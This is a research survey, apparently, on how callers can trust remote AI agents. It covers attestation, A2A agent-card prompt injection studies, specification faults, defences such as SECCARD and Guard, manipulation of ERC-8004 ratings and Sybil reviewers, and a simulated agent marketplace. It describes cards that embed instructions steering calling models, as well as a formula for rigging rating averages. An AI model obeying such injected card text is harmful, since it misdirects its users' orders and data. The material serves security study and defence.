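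Giving evaluators more access creates more risk for the provider. Charnock and colleagues mention leaks of trade secrets and the staff time needed to supervise evaluators, but they think companies can manage both with measures such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a dedicated contact person. Time also limits evaluations. Two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

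Even a thorough AL3 audit covers only the system the auditor saw. The importer would still need evidence that the broker was running the same system in January.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can provide evidence of what software they are running. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor where software runs protected from the machine's operator. As the software loads, the hardware computes a measurement of it, usually a hash, and signs it. A caller can compare this hash with the one for the approved version.

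This evidence doesn't depend on how the agent answers questions, so it avoids a weakness of all the tests above. It also shows more than a signature on an agent card, which identifies the card's publisher but not the software behind it.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model running on one NVIDIA H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced 2.88% fewer tokens per second, and the first token took 79 milliseconds to arrive instead of 68. With only one request at a time, it produced about 15% fewer tokens per second. A busy provider could probably accept this slowdown, although the test covered only one model on one processor.

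Adoption is the larger obstacle. The provider must own suitable hardware and agree to supply the signed measurements, and the caller must trust the hardware's manufacturer. The caller must also know what the hash represents. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source software and a way to verify model hashes. The broker wants to keep its instructions and past decisions secret, so the importer would need an auditor to read them and vouch for the hash.

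Attestation could also help protect data. Cai and colleagues note that a trusted execution environment can keep a customer's input private if it has the right settings. If an auditor had confirmed that the approved software deletes the product table after each job, the hash would be evidence that this software was handling the importer's order. The protection would end if the software sent the data on cleaning products to the chemicals specialist, unless that company's system was attested too.

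The hash also can't show whether the agent works in the importer's interest. Suppose the cutting board could reasonably go under either of two codes, and one requires a permit that the broker charges to help obtain. The approved instructions might tell the agent to prefer that code. The hardware would correctly confirm that the broker was running the approved version, and the importer would pay for a permit it might not have needed.

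## Security studies of agent cards

Trial orders, audits and hardware attestation apply to a remote agent that the importer has already chosen. To choose one, the calling agent reads agent cards, each written by a provider that wants the work. The text of these cards enters the model's input alongside the importer's instructions. Language models don't reliably distinguish the two, so text that should only describe an agent can steer the model like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

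Like an agent card, an installed skill puts third-party text into the model's input, but the firm can read that text and lock the version first. A calling agent that searches a directory may read dozens of cards without a person seeing any of them.

### Where the provider's text reaches the model

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) traces the steps between finding an agent and calling it. The calling agent's software obtains the addresses of candidate agents, downloads their cards, and copies the free text, such as names, descriptions and skills, into the model's input. The software sends its first message only after the model has chosen which agent to call. A hostile card can therefore affect the model before the provider's agent has received any task.

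Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes how a booking system chose an agent for each request. The software combined the user's request, its standing instructions, the available tools and every stored agent card into one prompt, then asked the model which agent to use. Because the prompt included every card, a provider's text could affect the model even when the user needed a different agent.

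The text of an agent card can influence the choice of agent without containing any instruction. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) found in a small test of older models that a more positive description was often enough to decide which agent got the job.

The A2A project warns developers in the notes to *a2a samples*, its collection of example programs, to treat everything from an outside agent, including its agent card, as untrusted. The project makes developers responsible for protecting their own systems.

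### What 310 published cards contained

To see what providers publish, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for a card on 36.1 million domains taken from a public archive of the web. They found 310 valid cards, or about one per 116,000 domains. The count is incomplete, since APIs.io listed 421 providers with cards in September. The researchers discarded any file that lacked a required field, which probably removed some cards in the older 0.3 format.

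Two people separately classified 310 agent cards and agreed on 300. After they discussed the other ten, the totals were 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis service, and its marketing text included a sentence with instructions for other agents to recommend the service ahead of its rivals.

Openly hostile cards were therefore rare in this sample, but the readers judged only the cards' text. They would have counted a provider as benign if it stole its callers' data but had a modest, well-written card.

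From these cards and earlier research, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues derived ten kinds of manipulation, which they sort by purpose:

| Purpose | Kinds of manipulation | What a dishonest customs broker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the choice | Instructions to the calling model; inflated claims; text aimed at software that checks cards | Claim an accuracy rate it has never measured |
| Misstate abilities | False skills; skills that are harmless alone but risky together; skills unrelated to the agent's purpose | Offer to classify chemicals without knowing how |
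| Avoid detection | Disguised characters; padding; misleading addresses; missing or contradictory fields | Give an address that resembles a better-known broker's |

Some of this is hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising. The readers disagreed ten times, always about whether a card was benign or suspicious.

### From a misleading card to a wrong result

A misleading card does little harm if somebody notices the problem later in the task. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens, using 975 pairs of simulated business tasks in health care, finance, logistics, research and travel. Each pair had a normal task and one in which a participant misused something it was entitled to publish or send, such as its own card. This participant had ordinary login credentials and didn't break into anything.

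In one finance task, a coordinating agent needs to know whether a batch of payments has been approved. A dishonest service changes its description so that the coordinator chooses it as the source. Another agent then either accepts the service's answer and prepares the payments, or checks the approval records and withholds the payments. Liu and colleagues count the coordinator's choice as a local success for the attack, but they count harm only if the final outcome changes.

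They ran every task with three models (MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra), which made 5,850 runs. A third of the pairs used A2A, and the rest used two other agent protocols, ANP and BCS. The A2A results most relevant to cards concern false identities and false abilities:

| Deviation under A2A | Local success, across the three models | Share of local successes that led to harm |
|---|---|---|
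| Identity | 98.0–100% | 84.9–87.5% |
| Abilities | 97.3–99.9% | 80.7–83.3% |

Later agents stopped some attacks by asking for evidence, rechecking the task's rules or writing their own scripts to verify an answer. They were much better at this in some other parts of the study. For example, when a participant sent misleading content over ANP, the local attack succeeded in at least 89% of runs with each model, but only 7% to 19% of those successes led to harm. In the customs example, the accountant may be the only later check, so nobody will catch a bad choice of broker if the calling agent copies the 200 codes straight into a declaration.

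The harm in these tests consisted of changed decisions and records in a simulation. The same model played the agents and judged some of the outcomes, so it could have repeated its own mistakes. Some of the A2A percentages also don't fit the described design. One unfinished pair among 325 would lower a completion rate to 99.7%, yet one group has a rate of 99.8%. Repeated trials can't explain this, because the total of 5,850 runs leaves no room for them, but an unusual method of averaging might. The rates of harm are high, but their exact values are less informative.

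Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model could identify the agent responsible for the harm. The model scored 20% with A2A's own records, on a measure that penalises both false accusations and missed culprits. It scored 100% when the records also linked each choice of agent to the message delivered, how that message was used and the final effect. The importer could record which cards its agent read and what the agent did with the reply, but could not log every participant as Liu and colleagues did, because an outside caller would never see some of them.

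### Faults in the specification and faults in the software

Liu and colleagues tested particular programs, so their results don't separate weaknesses in A2A from weaknesses in the software that uses it. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined only the text of version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification. It assumed that every participant follows all the rules and turns on every optional protection, including signed cards, so any attack that still works must exploit a gap in the specification.

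The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 short statements, then used these to build a map of the states an exchange can be in and the steps between them. The final map had 37 states and 76 steps. Five searches of the map for harmful sequences produced 17 possible faults, and an automated check removed one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand, confirming eleven, rejecting four and finding one duplicate. A model given the specification but not the map produced nine possible faults, and the same automated check removed all of them.

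The paper reports an accuracy of 84.6%, which is only possible if the method missed no faults. But the reviewers assessed only faults that the method had flagged, so the specification may have others.

Two of the eleven faults concern agent cards. The skills listed on a card are the provider's own claims, and A2A has no standard way to attach outside evidence for them. The specification also does not fully define how callers should decide which signing keys to trust.

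Lotfi and colleagues rate two other faults as the most severe. A context identifier has no owner, so if another of the broker's customers learned the importer's identifier, they could start a task in the same conversation and receive answers based on the importer's data. A2A also doesn't pass on the original caller's identity when an agent delegates part of its task to another agent. If the chemicals specialist asks for a login, the request can reach the importer without showing who made it.

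The researchers reported these two faults and possible fixes to A2A's maintainers, but left the two card faults out of that report. The project's technical steering committee replied and is working with the researchers on the specification. Because the report didn't cover the card faults, the reply isn't evidence of the committee's view on cards.

The specification could provide a standard place for evidence from an outside examiner, although the maintainers could reasonably object that no protocol can guarantee that advertising is true and that directories are a better place to check it.

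Providers also make mistakes. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 65 providers' cards for APIs.io in July. His overall pass rate is unreliable because he used the same questionable field name as the later catalogue, but he also found that twelve cards listed their skills in the wrong form and one had no name. Such mistakes make deliberate manipulation harder to detect, since a missing field could be a trick or an oversight.

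| Weakness | Where it arises | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| No standard evidence for skills | Specification | A2A's maintainers |
| Conversations without an owner | Specification | Maintainers; until then, providers can add their own check |
| Caller's identity lost in sub-delegation | Specification | Maintainers |
| Model follows instructions in a card | Calling agent's software; the specification has no guidance on judging a card's content | Developers of calling agents |
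| Malformed card | Provider's software | Provider |
| Missing or unchecked signature | Choices by provider and caller, which the specification permits | Provider and caller |

### What a signature on a card establishes

A provider signs its card with a private key, and a caller checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed this card and nobody has altered it since. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, explains that someone who changed an unsigned card on its way to the caller could redirect the caller's tasks to another server, remove a login requirement or add abilities the agent doesn't have.

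A valid signature on an agent card, like one on a directory record, doesn't make the provider's claims true. It also doesn't commit the broker to any particular behaviour once it has the product table.

A signature on an agent card reliably identifies the signer only if the caller got the public key from a source it already trusts, such as a contract or a certificate authority. If the caller instead takes the key from a location given in the card, an impostor can sign the card and supply its own matching key.

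Signing agent cards is optional in A2A, although the specification recommends that callers check any signature they find, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). In AG2's framework, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately, so a broker could sign a card that no caller checks. A caller that accepts unsigned cards gets little protection from checking signatures, because anyone who can alter a card can also remove its signature.

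Signature checks can also fail by accident. The programs that sign and check a card must convert it into exactly the same bytes, so a small difference in how they treat empty fields can make a genuine signature appear invalid.

Nobody seems to have published a proper count of signed cards. Neither Guirao Aguilera and colleagues nor Lane gives one. Pico claims in *Every A2A agent card now has a free trust report page* that almost none of about 50 cards in one public directory had verifiable origins or signed capabilities. He doesn't give an exact number, and he runs the service that grades these cards, so he has an interest in finding them inadequate. Software support for signing is also fairly new. In December 2025, eight months after the protocol's launch, sokoliva's code change *feat* added tools for signing and checking cards to A2A's official Python library.

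### Defences when the calling agent reads a card

Researchers have tested defences less often than attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of security research on multi-agent systems, identified 44 evaluations, of which 42 tested an attack or failure. Only 16 of those 42 also tested a defence.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose SECCARD, a program that examines a card before the calling agent's model reads it. SECCARD first checks the required fields. It then applies fixed rules to detect warning signs such as disguised characters and suspicious addresses. Finally, a separate language model classifies the text as benign, suspicious or malicious. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can't make it send data or call another agent.

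The researchers tried nine models as the judge, using the 310 real cards and ten manipulated versions of each of 60 benign cards. The table gives results for four of the models. For the manipulated cards, a judge had to recognise at least the intended severity.

| Judge | Suspicious or malicious real cards caught (of 28) | Benign real cards flagged (of 282) | Manipulated cards caught (of 600) | Average time per manipulated-set card |
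|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 97.0% | 4.4 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 68.8% | 1.1 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 88.0% | 2.8 seconds |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 33.7% | 8.3 seconds |

GPT-5.5 did best overall, but more than a third of the real cards it flagged were benign. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every untrustworthy card, but it also flagged nearly half the benign ones, which would exclude many honest brokers. In Rodriguez's simulated directory, an exact search returned 39 agents on average, and GPT-5.5 would need almost three minutes to check that many cards one after another. A directory could save its users this wait by checking each card once, then again whenever it changed.

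These tests measure whether a judge recognises manipulated text, not whether the text would have misled a calling agent. They also don't include attackers who keep revising a card until it passes. A judge that sees only the card can't distinguish a plausible lie from the truth, because the broker's card can include the claim "Classifies household goods" whether or not the broker does this well.

In *Cartograph* (2026), which is designed for tool servers rather than A2A agents, the directory's operator writes and signs its own description of each tool. The operator may use the publisher's text as a hint but never copies it word for word, which should keep most hidden instructions away from the calling agent. Signing 22 descriptions took less than 50 milliseconds, and verifying one signature took less than a millisecond. Those times don't include checking whether a description is accurate,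 and a false claim could survive the rewriting.

Lotfi and colleagues propose letting an outside examiner sign a statement about a particular skill, much as auditors do in NANDA. Before sending a sensitive task, a caller would have to check the statement with a key from a source it already trusts. Adding this requirement to a formal model of the protocol removed the fault. They didn't measure what it would cost to examine real agents, and the statement wouldn't cover the agent's later behaviour.

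Liu and colleagues limit the effects a remote agent can have after the calling agent has read its card. Their Guard checks whether there is enough evidence for each proposed use of a card or reply. In tests on the 195 finance pairs with MiniMax-M3, local success for false abilities under A2A fell from 93.5% to 46.8%, and the share of those successes that led to harm fell from 80.9% to 20.9%. Together, these figures suggest that harmful outcomes fell from about three in four tasks to one in ten, although the paper's averages don't multiply exactly.

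The protection kept some tasks from finishing. Across all A2A finance tasks, the completion rate fell from 99.4% to 96.4%, and for false abilities under BCS it fell from 100% to 76.7%. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much time or computation the protection added.

The Guard can also accept a reply as data while preventing it from authorising an action. The importer's agent could then enter the broker's 200 codes in a draft declaration, but nothing in the broker's card or reply could make the agent file the declaration or disclose the purchase prices.

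## Ratings of remote agents: the ERC-8004 registries

Liu and colleagues' Guard limits the harm that a bad customs broker could cause, but it doesn't help the importer's agent choose a good one. Ratings from earlier customers could help with that choice. If a hundred firms have rated Example Customs Brokers, the importer's agent can read their ratings before it sends any product data.

Ratings can also change how providers behave. The importer needs 200 codes now and may never order again, so the broker has little to lose by doing the job carelessly. If future customers will read the importer's rating, the broker could also lose their orders by doing careless work. Ratings can therefore give a provider some of the incentive to do good work that a regular supplier gets from the prospect of repeat business.

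### Why ratings are hard to trust

A provider with bad ratings can return under a new name. Suppose a broker earns $1 on an order it handles properly and $5 on an order it skimps on. If new names are free and callers treat newcomers like established providers, the broker can skimp on every order and keep changing its name. Callers could respond by paying newcomers so little that their first ten orders bring no profit. Each new name would then cost the broker $10 in lost profit, more than the extra $4 it gains by skimping, but honest newcomers would lose $10 too.

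Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem with a model in which many players meet at random, can change their names and sometimes make mistakes. They proved that no stable pattern of behaviour in the model allows much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues". An entry fee would let callers trust newcomers immediately, but would keep out some who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also suggested free names that nobody can replace, which requires someone to ensure that each person gets only one.

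Because new identities are easy to create, a provider can also praise itself through Sybil reviewers, which are reviewer accounts that seem separate but that one party controls. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

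Honest customers may not write accurate ratings either. The broker could retaliate for a bad rating by refusing the importer's next order or, if the importer runs an agent of its own, by rating that agent badly. Customers who fear this may give no rating or an inflated one. The importer may also not learn that a customs code was wrong until the authorities check its declarations months later, so a rating written on the day of delivery would mostly reflect speed and presentation.

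Ratings of installed skills have many of the same problems but matter less, because a user can also read the skill.

### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004 is a standard for identifying and rating agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single company controls. Singh's (2026) guide for developers reports that people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. In the discussion thread *ERC-8004*, its proposers describe it as an extension of A2A that lets agents from different organisations find and hire each other without already trusting each other.

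Blockchain users act through addresses, also called wallets, which anyone can create for free. They pay the network a small fee, called gas, for each entry they write. ERC-8004 has three registries for these entries.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that shows who owns the entry. The token uses the same format as the digital collectibles known as NFTs. According to *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), which covers the first 10,000 registrations on Ethereum, fuller descriptions and service addresses are kept off the chain. The chain holds a link to a registration file, which can list services such as an A2A address.

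Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification makes the tokens transferable. A broker could build up good ratings and then sell the token to a stranger, who would get the ratings too because they are attached to the agent's number. The broker could also keep the token and replace the agent's model.

The reputation registry holds the ratings. If the importer rated the customs agent, the record might look like this:

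| Part of the record | Example | Where it is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The customs agent's number | On the chain |
| Reviewer | The importer's wallet address | On the chain |
| Value and decimal places | 805 and 1, meaning 80.5 | On the chain |
| Two tags | "accuracy" and "household-goods" | On the chain |
| Service rated | The agent's A2A address | On the chain |
| Supporting file (optional) | Comments, a task identifier, proof of payment | Usually elsewhere, with a link on the chain |

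The reviewer can revoke the record, and the agent's owner can reply to it. The contract (the blockchain program that enforces the rules) rejects ratings from an agent's registered owner or authorised operator but accepts them from any other address, even if the reviewer has never used the agent.

The validation registry is for independent checks. For example, someone could ask a validator to rerun a job, or to provide a cryptographic proof or hardware attestation of how the agent produced its answer. The specification doesn't cover payments, but its examples show how proof of payment could support a rating.

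### Most registrations don't lead to a working agent

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004 on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains. They collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026, along with payment records and the linked files.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
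| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The percentages in the third row imply that only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that declared a service endpoint. The paper's abstract calls these endpoints "live", but the detailed count didn't require them to work, so some may not have answered a call. But the count may also have missed some working agents with faulty files, because a file counted as valid only if its type field matched the standard's text exactly.

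Some entries are empty because a platform registered agents in bulk to hand out later, as the account associated with a platform called Nookplot did with 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens. Other entries come from templates. One description, of a trading agent for several blockchains, appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BSC. Most of the remaining empty entries will probably stay empty, because agents that added a link after registration usually did so within a day.

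UDDI's public registry also had many useless entries, but its operators could at least have removed them. ERC-8004 has no standard test for whether an agent is live. Xiong and colleagues recommend adding one so that search tools can hide inactive entries.

### Why an average score can fail

Suppose ten customers each give the customs agent an honest rating of 80, and an eleventh reviewer enters 10,000. The average becomes (10 × 80 + 10,000) / 11, or about 982. The contract accepts the 10,000 because it only rejects values beyond 10³⁸ in either direction.

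An attacker can also choose the resulting average precisely. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the attacker wants an average of *t*, the value to enter is:

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The attacker can raise the customs agent's average from 80 to 90 by entering 190 (11 × 90 − 10 × 80), or lower it to zero by entering −800. A long record of honest ratings offers little protection. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

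Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would prevent this, and using the median (the middle value) would make extreme ratings matter less. The table shows what these changes would do for the customs agent with its ten ratings of 80:

| Method | Score after one rating of 10,000 | False ratings needed to reach 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with no limit | 982 | 1 |
| Mean, with values above 100 counted as 100 | 82 | 10 |
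| Median, with the same limit | 80 | 10 |

With either change, an attacker who can create reviewers cheaply just needs more of them.

Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100 on Base, but most were probably not attacks. Reviewers had tagged 730 of them "revenues", apparently to report an agent's income. The standard lets people record response times, percentages, yes-or-no answers and dollar amounts in the same field. A caller can request the average for a single tag, but some tags mix scales too. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, which suggests that some reviewers scored out of five and others out of a hundred. A 5 out of 5 from one reviewer would then lower the average of an agent that another reviewer had given 60 out of 100.

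### What a fraction of a cent buys

The median gas cost of writing one rating, stored as a feedback record, was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues also treat this as the cost of manipulating a typical agent's score, because one record was enough to raise the median agent's score above 90, their threshold for a trusted agent.

Among agents on Base with payments that the researchers could attribute to them, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating. Manipulation is therefore cheap relative to what agents earn, but this doesn't show that it is profitable. An attacker wouldn't collect all of an agent's past income by changing its score, and the study didn't measure whether scores influenced which agents people hired.

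The cost matters more when an attacker needs several ratings. Ten ratings would be enough to raise the customs agent's score to 90, even with the limit of 100, and would cost about 2.7 cents in gas on Base. If the score counted only one rating per reviewer, the attacker would also have to put a little money in ten wallets.

### How the researchers identified Sybil reviewers

A new wallet can't pay gas until someone sends it money. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked up which address had first funded each reviewer, then traced that funder's own first funder, and so on. If several reviewers led back to the same source, even on different blockchains, they flagged them as Sybil reviewers. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BSC and 90.6% on Base.

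Wallets that share a funder may belong to different people. Two strangers could withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange and receive it from the same address. A platform could also pay the first gas fees for its genuine customers. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but an exchange can pay from an ordinary address. The paper doesn't discuss exchanges or give an error rate for the method. The percentages are better read as the share of reviewers with a suspicious connection than as the share proven to be fake.

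The method can also miss coordinated reviewers. A careful attacker could fund each wallet from a different source. The method also excludes smart contracts, so it can miss wallets funded through one, as it does in the paper's clearest case of coordination. One operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again. The researchers found this group by tracing the contract's funding transactions back to the operator.

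Behaviour like this makes the overall finding more credible, at least for the largest groups. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. They submitted 6,295 of them within 24 hours. But 73% of the group's scores were exactly 70, which would be an odd choice for someone trying to promote an agent. The reviewers could be an automated testing service, for example. Their ratings might then not be fraudulent, but the 20 accounts would still make one party's opinion look like the opinion of many.

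### What remained without the flagged ratings

Xiong and colleagues then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated every score. The paper gives two slightly different sets of results:

| Rated agents left with no ratings | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the abstract | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| In the main analysis | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but in both versions most rated agents on BSC and Base had no ratings left to average.

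On Ethereum, manipulation was concentrated on the agents that a caller was most likely to consider. Of the 253 rated agents that had a valid registration file and declared a service, 205 had flagged ratings. Among those that also had at least one unflagged rating, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 15.9 points. About three-quarters of all rated agents on Ethereum had no flagged ratings, but many of these had no working registration file, so a caller couldn't have hired them.

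Removing the coordinated reviewers' ratings usually raised the scores of agents that still had other ratings, by a median of 10.3 points on BSC and 9.0 on Base. The coordinated reviewers had therefore lowered many scores. They may have been attacking competitors or just entering values on a different scale.

The remaining ratings may not be genuine either. At least 95% of the records on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor an identifier for a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the kind used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services. The other 93.8% could still include real customers, such as an importer that paid the broker by monthly invoice or used a different wallet for payments.

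### The proposers' reply

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving feedback, but they don't publish the reply. The specification addresses some of the criticism. In it, the proposers warn that an average of everyone's ratings is open to Sybil attacks, and the averaging function requires the caller to supply a list of reviewers. Callers can also filter ratings by tag. The proposers designed the registry as a public record and expect other services to use it to develop more complex scores off-chain.

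If the importer's agent counts only ten reviewers it trusts, an eleventh reviewer can't affect the score by giving a rating of 10,000. But the importer still needs to find ten trustworthy reviewers who have used the customs agent. According to Xiong and colleagues, the services that were supposed to rate the reviewers don't yet exist. One company, Helixa, calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base, but the score only helps callers who use Helixa.

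As its proposers defend it, the standard is also more modest than its title, "Trustless Agents", suggests. A commenter in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread objected that it was "fundamentally a registry for service endpoints". A public record of opinions can help a caller who knows which opinions to believe, but most callers looking for an unfamiliar agent don't know which to believe.

### Proof of payment

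Requiring proof of payment would stop people from rating agents they had never hired. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025) proposed this before ERC-8004 existed. In its design, only agents that have done business with a provider can rate it. Alternatively, callers could infer a provider's reputation from how many payments it receives and how often customers return.

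A provider can still hire itself through a false customer. If the broker pays its own agent $1 this way on a platform that charges 10%, it gets 90 cents back, so the false rating costs it 10 cents plus gas. With Vaziry and colleagues' second method, the broker could also fake a loyal customer by repeating the payment every week.

ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof of payment but doesn't check it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the records with such proof, the same share as among records with no evidence. They conclude that the proof means little because a reviewer can enter anything in the field. However, an appendix to their paper shows that 669 of these records point to real payments. All but one of those payments went into the same escrow account, which holds a customer's money until the job is done. Many of the flagged reviewers therefore seem to have cited real payments.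 They may have been paying themselves, or genuine customers whose wallets shared a funder.

Xiong and colleagues recommend checking that the payment went to the rated agent's registered wallet. But an escrow account pays the provider later, usually at an address other than the registered one, so this check would reject nearly all the proofs now on Base. The check would have to trace the payment through the escrow account. Even then, it would only show that somebody paid for the work, and the importer also needs to know whether the codes were right.

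### Trusted reviewers and deposits

Ratings from known reviewers are much harder to fake. A trade association could publish its members' wallet addresses, and the importer's agent could ignore everyone else or give them less weight. If it ignored them, the broker could create a thousand more reviewers without changing the result. But few members may have tried any particular agent, and a good new broker would start with no ratings that count. Rated agents on Ethereum had only two ratings each on average before filtering.

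Xiong and colleagues suggest another kind of weighting that doesn't need a list of members. The registry would group wallets by funder and limit each group's influence. This would have greatly reduced the effect of the 20 reviewers on BSC. But it could treat all the customers of an exchange as one reviewer, and attackers would learn to use separate funders.

Requiring reviewers to put down a deposit, which they would lose if a dispute showed their rating to be false, would make false ratings more expensive. With a $5 deposit and a one-in-five chance of being caught, a false rating would cost an average of $1, hundreds of times the current fee on Base. Disputes about tariff codes might be fairly easy to settle, since the authorities publish rulings, but somebody would still have to judge complaints that an agent was slow or gave poor explanations. Deposits would also discourage honest customers,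 who already have little reason to spend time on a review.

Deposits might work better for providers. If the broker had to lock up $500 to list its agent and could lose the money for bad work, changing its name would no longer be free. But like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, a deposit could exclude a small specialist that doesn't have $500 to spare.

### Independent tests and marketplace operators

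An independent tester could run the importer's 20-product test and publish the result, so that callers wouldn't have to rely on customers' opinions. The validation registry is meant to hold such results, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the main networks during their study. A related proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, defines five kinds of verification and a standard risk score from 0 to 100 for agents registered under ERC-8004. These checks concern security, so an agent could pass all of them and still put the cutting board under the wrong code.

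A validator could also check finished work instead of a trial order. Checking all 200 codes might cost as much as the original job, so the validator could check a random ten. If ten of the 200 codes were wrong, it would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one. Over many orders this would reveal a careless broker, and the broker couldn't prepare because it wouldn't know which products the validator would choose. But the validator would need to see the product data, and someone would have to pay it. If the broker chose and paid the validator, callers would have to worry about the validator's honesty too.

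A marketplace operator could combine several of these remedies. An operator that handles orders and payments knows who bought what, so it can accept ratings only from customers and ask them again after their customs declarations have gone through. It can also check providers' identities, hold their deposits and close the accounts of reviewers who cheat. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that in conventional finance, institutions check identities, open accounts and allocate liability before a software agent can be a party to a deal. Those steps are slow, but they also make it harder to come back under a new name.

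The operator would be the kind of central authority that Douceur argued was necessary and that ERC-8004 is meant to avoid. Callers would have to trust it not to hide bad ratings of the providers that bring in the most fees. Still, an operator that knows its customers and pays for occasional independent checks would give the importer better evidence than the open ratings that Xiong and colleagues studied.

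## Buyer agents facing sellers' agents: the Magentic Marketplace experiments

A good rating or test result can lead the importer's agent to a competent customs broker, but the agent then has to agree on terms with the broker's agent. The importer wants careful work at a low price, while the broker earns more by charging more and spending less time on the cutting board. In October 2025, Microsoft released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which language models do both the buying and the selling.

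### Whom each agent works for

Economists call this kind of delegation a principal-agent problem. A principal asks an agent (in this sense, any person, company or program) to act on their behalf. The agent may have other interests, and the principal can't see everything it does. The importer is the principal of the calling agent. The remote agent works on the importer's order, but its principal is the broker. Other companies, such as the chemicals specialist, may also pay the broker, for example through a commission for every cleaning product it passes on.

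The importer can lose money in several ways. The broker's agent may bargain better, so that the firm pays $180 for a job it could have got for $140. The calling agent may reveal that the firm would pay up to $200, and the broker's agent then asks for $200. Or the company that makes the calling agent may take a commission from one broker and steer the firm's orders there. A better model might prevent the bad bargain, and better software could keep the limit private, but neither would stop the company from steering orders for a commission.

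A firm that uses an installed skill has no seller's agent to bargain with during the job. The skill's author could still take money to recommend a certain broker, but anyone at the firm could read the recommendation.

### How the simulated market works

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a market where each customer has a buyer's agent and each business has a seller's agent. A buyer's agent can search for businesses, send messages and pay. A seller's agent can answer questions and send an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. The buyer's agent starts without information about which business can meet the request or at what price, and the seller's agent starts without information about the customer's budget.

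The researchers invented the customers and businesses. The customers wanted either Mexican food or a contractor, and the larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer asked for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The experiments measured how much each customer gained from a purchase:

*utility* = *value* × *fit* − *price*

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The value is $22, so paying $10 at a suitable restaurant gives a utility of $12. Paying $10 at a restaurant without live music gives a utility of −$10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases, so it leaves out the sellers' profits.

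The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

### Finding a business and asking questions

The researchers compared the agents with four simple rules that didn't use a language model:

| Condition | What the buyer knows | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Items only | Which businesses sell the items | Random |
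| Items and prices | Items and prices, but not extras | Cheapest |
| Items and extras | Items and extras, but not prices | Random |
| Optimal | Everything | Cheapest that meets every requirement |
| Agents, perfect search | The three best matches, and whatever the agent learns by asking | Agent decides |
| Agents, ordinary search | Pages of ten results for the agent's own query, and whatever it learns by asking | Agent decides |

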